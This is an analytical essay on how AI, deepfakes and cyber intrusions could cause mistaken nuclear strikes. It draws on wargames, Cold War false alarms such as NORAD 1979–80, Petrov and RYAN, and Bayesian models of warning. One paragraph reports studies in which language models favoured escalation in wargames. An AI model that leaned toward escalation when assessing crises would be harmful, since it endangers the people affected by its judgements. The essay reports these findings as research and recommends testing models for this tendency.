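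Language models have made forgery available to many more people. Lin argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that these models produce false content in enormous volumes and require far less expertise than earlier tools. The deception could also come from someone outside the crisis. Futter, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, quotes a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero, which asked whether hackers, state-backed or not, could trick early-warning networks into reporting an attack. A third party that expected someone else to be blamed would have little to fear from either side's nuclear weapons.

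Sceptics reply that nuclear systems are exceptionally hard to break into. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks notes that American nuclear weapons are not online and their control systems are purpose-built and have backups. Even Lindsay, who takes the danger seriously, wrote in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that the difficulties of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated".

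These objections are stronger for launch controls than for intelligence. A forger could mislead the people who decide whether to fire without gaining access to launch controls, because much of what those people know comes from outside the protected networks, including commercial satellite pictures, intercepted calls and news reports. The protected networks are also changing. Schneider and colleagues report that the United States has devoted more than $77 billion to replacing analogue command systems with digital ones. The first premise is therefore fairly safe to assume for some of the intelligence that leaders see, but much less certain for the sensors that would detect missiles in flight.

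### Whether a forgery would survive checking

Corrupting one source is not enough to mislead officials who compare it with others. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, describes how American officials might check a warning of attack. They could look at satellite data for activity at known military sites, review recent statements by foreign leaders, and search social media and foreign news for accounts from the ground. A forger would have to falsify all of these sources, or at least make sure that none clearly contradicted the others.

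Suppose a forger has a 5 per cent chance of fooling each of three sources. If the sources are independent, the chance of fooling all three is 1 in 8,000. But if the same program analyses all three, and the forger has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting it, the chance is at least 1 in 100. Sensor fusion can therefore weaken the protection of having several sensors, unless somebody also examines the raw data separately. Kunertova recommends that NATO diversify its early-warning systems.

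Software that detects fakes may also fail to keep up with the software that makes them. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests relying on institutional checks instead. An agency that cannot tell whether a recording is genuine can still ask where it came from and who else heard the conversation. Dumbacher mentions that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses a modest safeguard of this kind by labeling AI-generated content in its intelligence reports.

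These safeguards work only on information that passes through the agencies. Dumbacher notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them, and worries that policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices over an intelligence assessment. Favaro thinks the effect of these technologies depends less on their technical quality than on how much they amplify existing scepticism. A forgery that an agency would quickly expose could still do lasting harm if the country's leader already thinks the agency is dishonest.

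A deepfake video would be most likely to cause a nuclear crisis by making a real event look threatening, since it cannot make missiles appear on a radar screen. Dumbacher's examples follow this pattern. After watching a deepfake, an American leader might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on US allies. The forger would therefore need to make the video convincing and release it close to the time of such an event.

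Checking is less help to a distrustful leader, because it can expose a particular forgery but can't easily prove that nobody has tampered with anything. Kunertova warns that as military AI becomes more complex, operators will find it hard to tell foreign interference from an ordinary failure. Small incidents can already be difficult to explain. In December 2019 a survey drone crashed into a house in Britain because of interference with its satellite navigation, and Favaro reports that accident investigators had not disclosed the source of the interference. If engineers cannot explain a fault in a warning system, its users may keep suspecting sabotage long after the system works again.

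### Forgeries in real crises

A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, but they kept fighting. In 2023, another fake convinced some people that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full-scale mobilisation. Both cases, which Dumbacher cites, show that such fakes can spread quickly in wartime, but governments can consult sources that ordinary viewers don't have.

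In October 2022 Russian officials alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the allegation. Polina Sinovets, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), argues that Moscow's disinformation campaign, which included deepfakes, risked a war between Russia and NATO. Russia's leaders presumably knew the truth, since their own government was spreading the false information. Even if nobody had corrupted a government's intelligence, there was a danger that they might use the story as a pretext, or that their opponents might read it as preparation for a Russian nuclear attack.

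The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* uses the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, to show how AI makes misinformation faster and harder to untangle in a crisis. AI-generated half-truths circulated during the fighting, along with early claims about the destruction of Pakistani military assets. Pakistan's commanders could check claims about their own bases by contacting them, so this kind of falsehood is one of the easiest for a government to check. Ordinary Pakistanis and Indians could not do that, and a public that believes its forces are being humiliated, or are about to win, may press its leaders to escalate. It is unclear whether the forgeries affected any decision in Delhi or Islamabad. The conflict is good evidence that false information will circulate in a crisis between nuclear powers, but it does little to show that such information will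 drive them to nuclear use.

The same year, somebody imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to get information from his counterparts. This attempt is closer to Favaro's worry than a fake video for the public would be, because it targeted senior officials through a channel they might have trusted. It may be known only because it was discovered. A successful deception of a government could remain secret for decades, so public cases probably understate how often officials fall for forgeries.

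### When fear makes pre-emption pay

If a forgery does get through, or the suspicion of one takes hold, the leader has to decide whether to strike or wait. Let the cost of being struck first be 100 and the cost of striking first be S. Let p be the probability, in the leader's mind, that the enemy is about to attack. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, its expected cost is 100p. Striking costs S whether or not the enemy was really going to attack. Pre-emption therefore pays only if

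100p > S

Suppose a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, so that S is 30. The leader then has a reason to strike once p exceeds 0.3. If the enemy could still retaliate with most of its force, S might be 95. Then p would have to exceed 0.95, so even a badly frightened leader would do better to wait.

Distrust can discourage a first strike by raising the threshold for launching one. Leaders who suspect that someone has corrupted their targeting data must expect more enemy missiles to survive the strike and be fired back. If that raises S from 30 to 70, they should not strike unless they think an attack is at least 70 per cent likely.

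Distrust also changes p, raising or lowering it depending on which message the leader doubts. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent before a warning arrives, and the sensors always report a real attack and give a false warning only once in 1,000 times when there is no attack. After the warning, the chance of an attack is about 91 per cent. But if the leader also thinks there is a one in ten chance that somebody would forge such a warning, the chance of an attack is only about 9 per cent. With S at 30, the leader would have a reason to strike only if they trusted the warning.

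Doubting a reassuring picture has the opposite effect, because it can make the leader more afraid. Suppose that in a tense crisis the leader puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, and that the sensors then show no preparations. If the sensors would miss only one real attack in 100, the chance falls to about a quarter of 1 per cent. If the leader suspects that the enemy could hide half of all attacks, it falls only to 11 per cent. If the sensors are worthless, the chance stays at 20 per cent, so doubting them cannot make the leader more afraid than the crisis already justified.

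The discovery of tampering can push p above 20 per cent only if it is itself evidence of an attack. With S at 30, the leader would have a reason to strike if the discovery were more than 1.7 times as likely before an attack as at other times. With S at 70, it would have to be more than nine times as likely, and with S at 95, more than 76 times.

An intrusion into a computer network probably falls well short of the higher figures. Lindsay observes that states have reasons to penetrate each other's nuclear command systems in peacetime to gather intelligence, so finding an intruder does not show that war is coming. The sudden loss of several warning satellites during a crisis is much stronger evidence. Even then, the cause may be innocent, and Favaro notes that space weather and nearby satellites can also disrupt signals.

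The argument holds only if the leader loses confidence in the intelligence about whether an attack is coming but still trusts the intelligence about where to aim. This could happen if an enemy blinded a state's warning satellites but the state still knew where the enemy's silos were. But leaders who distrust all their intelligence, as Favaro describes, have less to gain from a disarming strike than leaders who distrust only their warnings.

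A smaller strike requires less intelligence. If a state fires a few nuclear weapons to scare its enemy into backing down, which Acton considers the more likely danger, it does not have to find hidden launchers, and bad targeting data would do little additional harm. Favaro's claim is more plausible for this kind of nuclear use, although the leader would still have to believe that the enemy would back down rather than retaliate.

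Leaders who are deceived by false intelligence are in a worse position than leaders who distrust their intelligence. A convincing false warning raises p, the perceived chance of attack, and a false target list lowers the leader's estimate of S, the loss from striking first. A leader who wrongly thinks that software has found every enemy launcher may estimate that loss at 30 when it is really 95. That leader would feel well informed and would strike at a 31 per cent chance of attack.

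The model includes only two options, striking and waiting. Leaders can also disperse their forces, put them on alert, threaten the enemy or call its leaders. Experiments can help fill this gap by showing which of these options people choose.

### What players did when their command system was at risk

Schneider and colleagues ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan, choosing from 16 possible actions, and its members then answered a survey.

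The researchers varied only the two sides' cyber weapons. Some teams learned of a vulnerability in their nuclear command system. The neighbour had a way in that would probably work and would stop them from launching. Others had the same kind of weapon, called an exploit, to use against the neighbour. A third set of teams had both, and a fourth had neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were almost identical, and both left uncertain how long the effect would last.

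| Team had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, although they should have been the most likely to do so if fear of losing control caused pre-emption. No team's plan gave fear about the vulnerability as a reason for nuclear use, and many players with only the vulnerability (60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second) thought it led to greater nuclear restraint. One team wrote that it should avoid nuclear war because the enemy could reach its command system but it could not reach the enemy's.

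Confidence in the exploit was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both the exploit and the vulnerability. A little over 30 per cent of teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that described counterforce campaigns, all but four planned a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command. Many teams intended to follow the cyberattack with air strikes or special forces. Schneider and colleagues conclude that players put too much faith in the exploit, whose effects were as uncertain as those of the vulnerability.

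The vulnerability did lead some teams to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to plan to automate the launch, to make sure they could retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a false report of a computer intrusion could start a nuclear war. This path to a mistaken first strike is less direct than the one Favaro describes, but it has some experimental support.

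However, the players faced a threat to their ability to launch, not false intelligence. People who think their missiles may not fire have a reason not to start a nuclear war, and several players gave that reason. A leader whose missiles work but whose satellite data may be false lacks this reason for restraint. The players could also trust what the organisers told them about their own vulnerability, whereas a leader in Favaro's scenario does not know what to trust.

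The samples were also small. If the 115 teams were evenly divided, each group had about 29, and some teams played only the first scenario. The 21 per cent of exploit-only teams that used nuclear weapons would be about six teams. Even if none of 29 vulnerable teams used them, the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, which would be frightening in a real crisis. Only 16 per cent of the players said they had nuclear expertise.

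A second set of games also gives little support to the idea that uncertainty about technology causes escalation. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis simulations with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. However, uncertainty about a rival's AI is different from doubt about one's own intelligence. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which players receive true reports, learn that some may be forged, and then decide whether to strike.

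### Secret access to nuclear command

A state may be in more danger if it does not know about a flaw in its command system. States can reveal their nuclear weapons without making them much less effective, and this helps rivals judge what they would lose in a war. But a cyber weapon usually works only while it is secret, because a victim who learns of it will repair the flaw or find a way around it. An attacker with secret access to an enemy's nuclear command therefore can't reveal this advantage to make the enemy back down. Gartzke and Lindsay call this a commitment problem.

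Suppose both sides in a crisis initially believe the defender's retaliation is 95 per cent likely to work. The attacker then gains secret access to the defender's command system and lowers its estimate to 20 per cent. The defender still believes the figure is 95 per cent, so neither side sees a reason to give way. In Lindsay's terms, the two no longer agree on the balance of power, which makes bargaining more likely to fail.

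In this case the defender is wrongly reassured, and the attacker is the one likely to strike first. The strike could still be a mistake, because the attacker may have misunderstood the network, or the defender may have fixed the flaw without realizing its significance. The defender would then retaliate. The wargame makes this more plausible, because its players showed the same kind of confidence in their exploits. AI could also make a hidden flaw harder for the defender to notice. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in command systems may give leaders false confidence in the information they see.

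Most writers have worried more about attacks that the victim detects, which might lead it to fire its weapons before it loses the use of them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but suggest that a victim who discovers that its deterrent is weaker than it thought may decide to compromise. Their reasoning fits the restraint of the vulnerable teams in the wargame. It may apply less if the victim expects to be attacked whatever it concedes, because compromising would then gain it very little.

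The design of the command network may determine which reaction prevails. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that highly centralised command or information hubs make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. If one successful intrusion could disable a whole arsenal, the attacker has more reason to try it and the defender has more reason to act first. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading functions across more sites and adding more links between them. Lindsay recommends backup communications and thinks states should tell their rivals about them. A rival that doubts an intrusion would work is less likely to risk a war that depends on it, and a backup link, unlike a cyber weapon, remains useful after its existence is known.

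### Whether a leader could strike before the truth came out

A forgery can cause a mistaken first strike only if it deceives people long enough for someone to launch. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, whether as a first strike or in retaliation, and nobody can recall a missile in flight. Dumbacher therefore fears that even a few minutes of deception could be disastrous.

But a leader who can strike quickly does not have to. An American president can wait, because submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack. A government has less freedom to wait if it fears losing most of its arsenal, or if its enemy is a neighbour whose missiles would arrive in minutes. The fourth premise is therefore more worrying for such governments.

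Pre-emption can also leave a leader more time to decide than launch on warning does. When sensors indicate that missiles are in flight, the leader must decide before they land. Intelligence that an enemy is only preparing to attack sets no fixed deadline, and each hour that passes without an attack is some evidence that the intelligence was wrong. A forger can try to create a deadline, for instance by specifying when the attack will begin, but a specific false claim gives officials more to check.

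Dumbacher suggests requiring presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike, or giving intelligence officers a set period to validate the information behind it. Because the United States could retaliate after an attack, accuracy should come before speed. This is a sensible rule with little downside, because a delay that applied only to first strikes would not slow retaliation. But it would not prevent a first strike by Russia or Pakistan based on forged intelligence.

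Dumbacher also wants to keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, and to limit it to jobs such as cybersecurity, business processes and ensuring that backup power comes on. The case for going that far is less clear. A program that combines sources is one more thing for an enemy to corrupt, but it might also flag a forged message that does not fit the other evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings among AI's possible benefits for nuclear security. An agency could get some of that benefit by running the program alongside its human analysts, on separate data, and investigating whenever their conclusions differed.

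## False alarms in early warning and intelligence assessment

American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks several times during the Cold War without any enemy interference. The causes included a training tape, a faulty computer chip and sunlight reflecting off clouds. Declassified records of some of these events are the best evidence of how people handle a mistaken warning.

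A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is neither under way nor coming. In a sensor alarm, a satellite, radar or computer display seems to show missiles in flight. In an assessment alarm, analysts or software infer from many smaller signs that an enemy is preparing to strike. Checking other sensors can usually resolve a sensor alarm within minutes, but an assessment alarm can last for years because the absence of an attack today does not prove that nobody is planning one.

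### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning satellites look for the heat of missile engines, but other things in the air and on the ground give off similar heat. As with software that looks for launchers, a more sensitive setting misses fewer launches but gives officers more harmless events to check. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records that duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America.

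Only four events led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the next level, which brings in the president. Two of the four involved real objects: a falling rocket body, and a missile that a Soviet submarine fired in training and whose possible targets looked unusual. Computers caused the other two.

On 9 November 1979 the computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that analyses warning data, showed a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape into a live computer, which passed the simulated attack on to much of the nuclear command network. Missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne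 command post took off without him.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliation. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the radars showed nothing either. Some officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. The failure was that exercise data could enter the live system. People caught it because they could still check with the radar sites.

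The next year's alarms came from a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD continuously sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the false alarms. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and,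 a little later, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the threat conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have needed to arrive. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already judged the warning false.

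According to the senators, a Pentagon officer called the threat conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. The 2023 reconstruction finds this explanation far too generous, since nobody explained why the officers could not have stopped earlier. It suggests that they kept following their checklists because the checklists did not cover what to do when nobody trusted the machine.

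Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that some bomber crews again started their engines. Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert, although NORAD had said within four minutes that there was no attack.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It said the chip cost 46 cents and the eventual fixes cost over $16 million. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the defence secretary,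 Harold Brown, told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert but expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis.

The senators have the better case about nuclear launch, since nobody came close to ordering one. But starting bomber engines is a visible step that a nervous adversary might misread. The senators' account suggests that the duty controller took this step even though NORAD had just told the command that it saw no launches. According to the 2023 reconstruction, no other account mentions that call.

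The repairs were mostly simple. NORAD added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, which it had never been able to see before. It also changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack warning. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

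### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect an American attack to begin with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the system. Soviet radars detected no missiles. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the system's designers had not allowed for.

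US-Soviet relations were much worse than in 1979. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, though much of the story comes from what he and his former commander said years later. He had no authority to launch weapons, but his judgement mattered because a report of a real attack would have given his superiors a frightening warning and very little time to respond.

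On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, and he consulted his advisers until the radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

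Analysts disagree about how alarmed Russian leaders were. The Cold War was over, and Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack. The underlying failure was administrative, and a more accurate radar would not have prevented it.

Petrov's reasoning would be risky as a general rule. Russian planners worried that a single missile exploding high above the country could blind their radars before a larger attack, so one missile from the Norwegian Sea could have alarmed them more than five from the American Midwest. A program that learned from 1983 to dismiss small numbers of missiles would have correctly dismissed the 1995 rocket, but it would also have dismissed the attack the Russians feared.

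### RYAN and the search for signs of attack

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a programme called RYAN, short for the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to find early signs that the West was planning a first strike. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, revealed many of its instructions. Moscow told its officers to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night, track the movements of senior officials, and watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid.

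Officers reported signs of a possible Western attack because Moscow had ordered them to, even when they doubted that one was coming. Moscow could then read their reports as confirmation of its fears. The programme had no comparable way of collecting evidence that the West was not preparing to attack.

RYAN also had a computer model, described in a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015. The model used about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data to compare Soviet power with American power, which it set at 100. Soviet leaders reportedly felt safe with a score of 60 to 70, but by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

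The model assumed that a weak Soviet Union would tempt the United States to strike. Bad economic figures could therefore lower the score, indicating greater danger, even if no American missile had moved. Nobody could check this assumption, even if the calculation itself was flawless.

In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet forces put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called this decision fortunate but poorly informed, because Perroots did not know how worried the Soviet side might be. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders believed the exercise might hide a real attack. No available evidence shows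 that the KGB's computer score of Soviet strength relative to the United States brought them close to ordering a strike.

### How likely an attack is after an alarm

As in the search for a few launchers among many lorries, even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Let p be the chance of an attack before the alarm, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm when there is none. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is

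dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In calm times, the probability of an attack in any case the system assesses might be 1 in 100,000. In 100 million such cases there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. It would also give nearly 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would indicate a real attack.

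In a severe crisis, p might be 1 in 100, and the same alarm would mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. The table shows that a second, independent sensor also changes this probability substantially.

| Chance of attack beforehand | One alarm | Two independent alarms | One alarm, second sensor sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

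The officers who doubted the 1979 warning because relations were calm were therefore reasoning well. But p has no measured value, and leaders estimate it from intelligence, so a false assessment alarm can make a false sensor alarm far more convincing. If leaders came to believe, through a program like RYAN, that the chance of attack before any alarm was 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 100,000, they would put the chance of attack after a sensor alarm at 91 per cent when it was really 1 per cent. In September 1983 the Soviet Union was running both RYAN and an unreliable satellite system.

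False alarms may also become more common in a crisis. Both sides move forces, hold exercises and jam each other's signals, so sensors pick up things that are rare in peacetime. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent, an alarm in the crisis example would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack. Officers who still assumed the peacetime rate would put the chance at 91 per cent.

The false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the system makes a judgement. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a system would give a false alarm about every three years if it made one judgement a day, but more than one a day if it made one every minute. Programs that examine more data from more satellites therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate per judgement to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

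### Why two sensors may not give two opinions

The United States requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect a missile's heat, and radars then track the missile. Sunlight on clouds can fool a heat sensor, but radar does not respond to it. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes this requirement as a safeguard against false alarms driving nuclear decisions.

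Two sensors give independent alarms if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. If one AI model interprets both sensors, their alarms may no longer be independent, even if nobody has tampered with the model. If the model mistakes a satellite reading for a launch, it could become more likely to interpret a faint radar echo as a missile. A single gap in its training could also cause both mistakes, or a software fault could affect everything it reports.

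Suppose that, because of these links, when the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second does too 10 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. In calm times, two alarms would then mean about a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 91 per cent. If the second sensor repeated the first one's false alarms half the time, the chance would be about 2 per cent, little more than after an alarm from a single sensor. The danger is that officers would still think they had two independent confirmations.

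In both 1979 and 1980, the false data entered the system after the sensor stage. The two-sensor rule helped because people could compare NORAD's processed picture with the sensors' own data. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI program instead of strange numbers. Calling NORAD might not have resolved the doubt if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion. An AI program would also be less likely to report that 220 missiles had already landed when there was no sign of them, so its mistakes might be harder to recognise.

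Besides letting officers see the raw data, a government could use a separate program for each sensor and train each program on different data. But programs from different suppliers may still have been trained on the same simulations.

The signs behind an assessment alarm are even less independent. Suppose an intelligence agency finds 20 signs, each 1.5 times as likely before an attack as at other times. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by more than 3,000. But a single military exercise could keep the lights on, move the officials and fill the car parks. If it caused all 20 signs, together they might deserve little more weight than one. AI makes it easier to collect thousands of such signs, so the error from treating them as independent could become much larger than it was under RYAN.

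### What a warning program can learn from

Horowitz pointed out that there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack on which to train AI. Missile tests and space launches do provide many real examples of a rocket engine's heat, and in 1980 the United States was already comparing satellite observations with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. A program can learn from such data whether something is a missile, but it has no real examples from which to learn whether several hundred missiles are a nuclear attack, or whether unusual activity at a base means an attack is coming.

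Engineers can fill the gap in training data with simulations, but a program trained this way learns what its designers think an attack looks like. If every simulated attack begins with hundreds of missiles, the program may miss one that begins with three. It may also mistake an exercise for an attack, because armies design exercises and simulations from the same war plans. The 1979 tape was convincing because it was made to resemble a real attack.

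*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that military training data remain limited compared with commercial data. It adds that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning people can follow and predict. Such systems are easier to inspect but can still be wrong. For example, a fixed rule that mistakes a certain reflection for a launch will do so every time the reflection appears.

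*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for SIPRI, cites research suggesting that the texts language models learn from describe escalation more often than de-escalation. In wargames, the models in these studies tended to favour escalation. The studies appeared in 2024 and 2025 and tested models that companies have since replaced, so they do not show how current models behave. They do give agencies a reason to test a model for this tendency before using it to assess whether an enemy is preparing for war.

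False alarm rates are easier to test than rates of missed attacks, because every day without an attack provides data. But very low rates still take a long time to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that a program gives a false alarm less than once in a million readings, engineers need about 3 million readings without a false alarm. At one reading a minute, this takes nearly six years. It takes longer if consecutive readings resemble each other, as they usually do.

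Even then, the result applies only to peacetime. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have produced fewer than 19,000 readings, too few for engineers to tell whether a program that had worked for years would keep working when both sides put their forces on alert.

### How AI could prevent false alarms

The strongest argument for AI in early warning is that it might recognise harmless events faster than people do. Hays reports that American officials are exploring AI to help distinguish real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. Software with data on the positions of the sun, the satellite and the clouds might have identified the 1983 reflection within seconds. The US Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with programs that pick missile trajectories out of clutter.

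Hays argues that clearer warning could give leaders more time to confer. If a program had resolved the June 1980 alarm in two minutes instead of 32, the bomber crews might not have started their engines. Saalman cites similar arguments from some Chinese scholars. A 2022 paper from Dalian Maritime University predicts that AI will make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely, and a 2018 Tsinghua University report argues that better reconnaissance can give more credible information to leaders who distrust each other.

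Several past false alarms could have been prevented without AI, however. Ordinary software could have checked whether NORAD's outgoing messages matched its incoming data, and NORAD installed such a check after June 1980. In 1995, a clerk could have forwarded Norway's launch notice to the Russian radar crews, although a language model might now do this more reliably by comparing every launch notice with every detection. AI's distinctive advantage is in interpreting ambiguous readings, and of the sensor alarms described here, only the Soviet one in 1983 clearly depended on such interpretation.

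Better equipment could also have made some of these problems less likely. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 GAO audit, found that the Air Force had begun replacing NORAD's computers in 1968, managed the work badly and tried to adapt unsuitable machines. A government that handles AI the same way could spend heavily and still have an unreliable system.

Fewer false alarms would also change how people react to the alarms that remain. If AI cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the chance that an alarm in calm times signalled a real attack would rise from 1 to about 9 per cent. Officers would be right to take each alarm more seriously. They would also have less practice at recognising false ones, and the remaining errors would be those that a very good program had failed to screen out.

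A government might also use the time that AI saves to launch sooner instead of checking longer. Hays recommends putting resilience and backup ahead of speed, and warns against automation that bypasses the sensors needed to confirm a first report. A sensible starting point would be to let AI list possible innocent causes of an alarm but not raise one alone, while officers followed the existing two-sensor rule. This would still carry a risk, because officers would lose time if the program wrongly attributed a real attack to an innocent cause.

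### What nuclear-armed states use

There is little public evidence about AI in nuclear warning, and writers often mix reports of what exists with guesses about what would be useful. The table separates the two for the three countries in Saalman's survey.

| State | Documented | Planned or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Automated recognition of missile heat since the 1970s; rule-based software in missile warning; a NORAD program that combines sensor data | More AI in the nuclear command system; AI that filters out false launch detections |
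| China | Official aim of stronger early warning and rapid response; research on AI that combines radar data | AI that sifts warning data for nuclear commanders |
| India | An official outline of nuclear command from 2003, with no public account of AI in it | Nuclear uses for software that evaluates threat patterns |

The American record is the most complete. Mishra and Reiner write that missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to people to validate. They also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors and has helped operators assess threats faster. Their account is good evidence that a command responsible for nuclear warning uses sensor fusion, but it does not show that Pathfinder decides whether a nuclear attack is under way.

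Mishra and Reiner also write that expert systems (programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists) are already used in nuclear command networks and speed up decisions. They name no deployed example, so this claim deserves less weight than the one about Pathfinder.

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He described opportunities to add AI to the nuclear systems architecture while keeping humans in charge. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had not mentioned AI directly. Yet Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of its nuclear command system. Cotton's statement is evidence of intent, but it does not show which warning tasks AI performs.

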